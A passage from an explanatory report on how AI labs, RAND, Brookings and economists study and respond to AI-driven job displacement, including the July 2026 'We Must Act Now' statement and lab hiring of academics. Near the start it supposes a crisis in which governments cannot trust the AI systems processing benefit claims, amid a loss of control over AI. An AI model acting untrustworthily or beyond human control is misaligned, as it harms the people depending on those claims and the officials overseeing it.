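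The labs' research usually studies those failures separately. Genewein and colleagues assume that researchers solve safety well enough, and Korinek and colleagues model jobs without including a loss of control over AI. In a real crisis, a government might have to pay emergency benefits to millions of people while being unable to trust the AI systems that process their claims.

The games are good evidence that officials lack plans, but much weaker evidence about how fast AGI would displace workers. RAND wrote the scenarios, and participants given an economic crisis would naturally discuss it.

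Other RAND researchers, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), made more specific recommendations for people outside government in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, which draws on interviews, earlier research and five tabletop exercises. They suggest that AI developers set up separate risk departments with a formal way to escalate concerns. A smaller company that uses AI but doesn't develop it could put a named executive in charge, keep a list of its AI systems and make sure people can override important decisions. Insurers, investors and large customers could reward safer developers, and employers and unions could plan for retraining before jobs disappear.

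In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, Price and Suresh (2026) consider options for responding if AI brings huge profits to a few companies, including regulation, special taxes and nationalisation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested that the public should share in AI's profits, but neither has proposed that the state take over AI companies. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts workforce policies into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Most of the labs' proposals would cushion or redirect workers. The main exception is Anthropic's possible rules on the pace of displacement.

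Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reported in October that leading labs were running their own wargames to rehearse for a public backlash against their products. Preparing for that is sensible, but a company studying how to survive public anger will learn different things from a government studying how to support people who have lost their jobs.

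Outsiders also collect data that labs don't have. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published a revised study of American employment that used more data. The study found no widespread displacement, but the employment gap it links to AI had widened to 19 percent among young workers. A lab's usage records couldn't have shown this, because they don't include the people a company never hired.

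### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a short statement on AI and the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, the economist who had left OpenAI ten months earlier. Sixteen Nobel laureates signed, and The Decoder lists Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among them. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to Lichtenberg (2026).

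The signatories say that AI could become "radically more powerful" over the next decade and cause a larger transformation than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to create incentives, guardrails and institutions now.

The statement can be criticized as vague. It doesn't claim to have answers, as Lichtenberg notes, and its call for "institutions" doesn't commit anyone to a particular tax or benefit. Supporters and opponents of state ownership of shares in AI companies could both sign it. A finance minister who agreed with all of it would still have to choose between the policies that OpenAI, Anthropic, and Jacobs and Imas have proposed.

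It is useful as evidence of what worries economists. Korinek told Lichtenberg that "we are driving in the fog". Governments benefit from knowing that economists at the labs, who have the best view of the technology, share this uncertainty with leading academics.

The two groups overlap, however. Lichtenberg introduces Korinek as a University of Virginia professor, but Korinek was by then on leave at Anthropic. Korinek also edited an academic volume with two of the other organisers, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026). Cunningham now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and commented on a draft of Anthropic's economic scenarios. In July, The Information counted at least 22 professors and researchers who had taken leave or stepped back from university posts that year, as AI labs recruited academics. Each move gives a lab more expertise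 and leaves fewer people to check its work from outside. A professor on leave may also find it easier to resign over a blocked paper, because they have a job to go back to.

### Whether the research has changed what labs do

Anthropic promised that its institute's findings would inform how the whole company acts. The clearest example of a product change came before the institute existed, when Anthropic let two of its models end abusive conversations alongside its research on model welfare. Google's rule that its models must not pretend to be human also fits the warnings of Gabriel's team, although that doesn't prove the warnings led to it. Both changes cost the companies very little.

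Near-term safety research has affected at least one release. Saunders reports that Anthropic gave about fifty partner organisations access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing. Anthropic limited access because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. There is no well-documented case of a lab delaying a model because of what its economists expected it to do to jobs. Labs could have made such decisions in private, but a lab that wanted credit for acting responsibly would have a reason to announce them.

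Hitzig's role between Anthropic's economists and its model developers makes such a change more likely there. The experiment with junior engineers would be a good place to start. Anthropic could have Claude Code explain more of its work to beginners, then test whether they learn more.

Budgets have changed more visibly. Anthropic's $200 million research fund and its planned share fund are serious commitments, but the company hasn't tied either to a particular result from its own post-AGI research.

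OpenAI's training programme is further from that research. OpenAI (2025) promised to teach people AI skills but admitted it couldn't predict how many jobs would change by a given date. The programme may well help people, but it also teaches them to use the kind of product OpenAI sells.

Short testing periods make it harder for economists to influence a release. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. An economist can't find out in nine days whether a model will reduce junior hiring. For economic research to affect a launch, a lab would have to decide beforehand which signs of harm in the labour market would make it change a product or slow its release. Anthropic has already proposed that governments tie their responses to the unemployment rate in a similar way.
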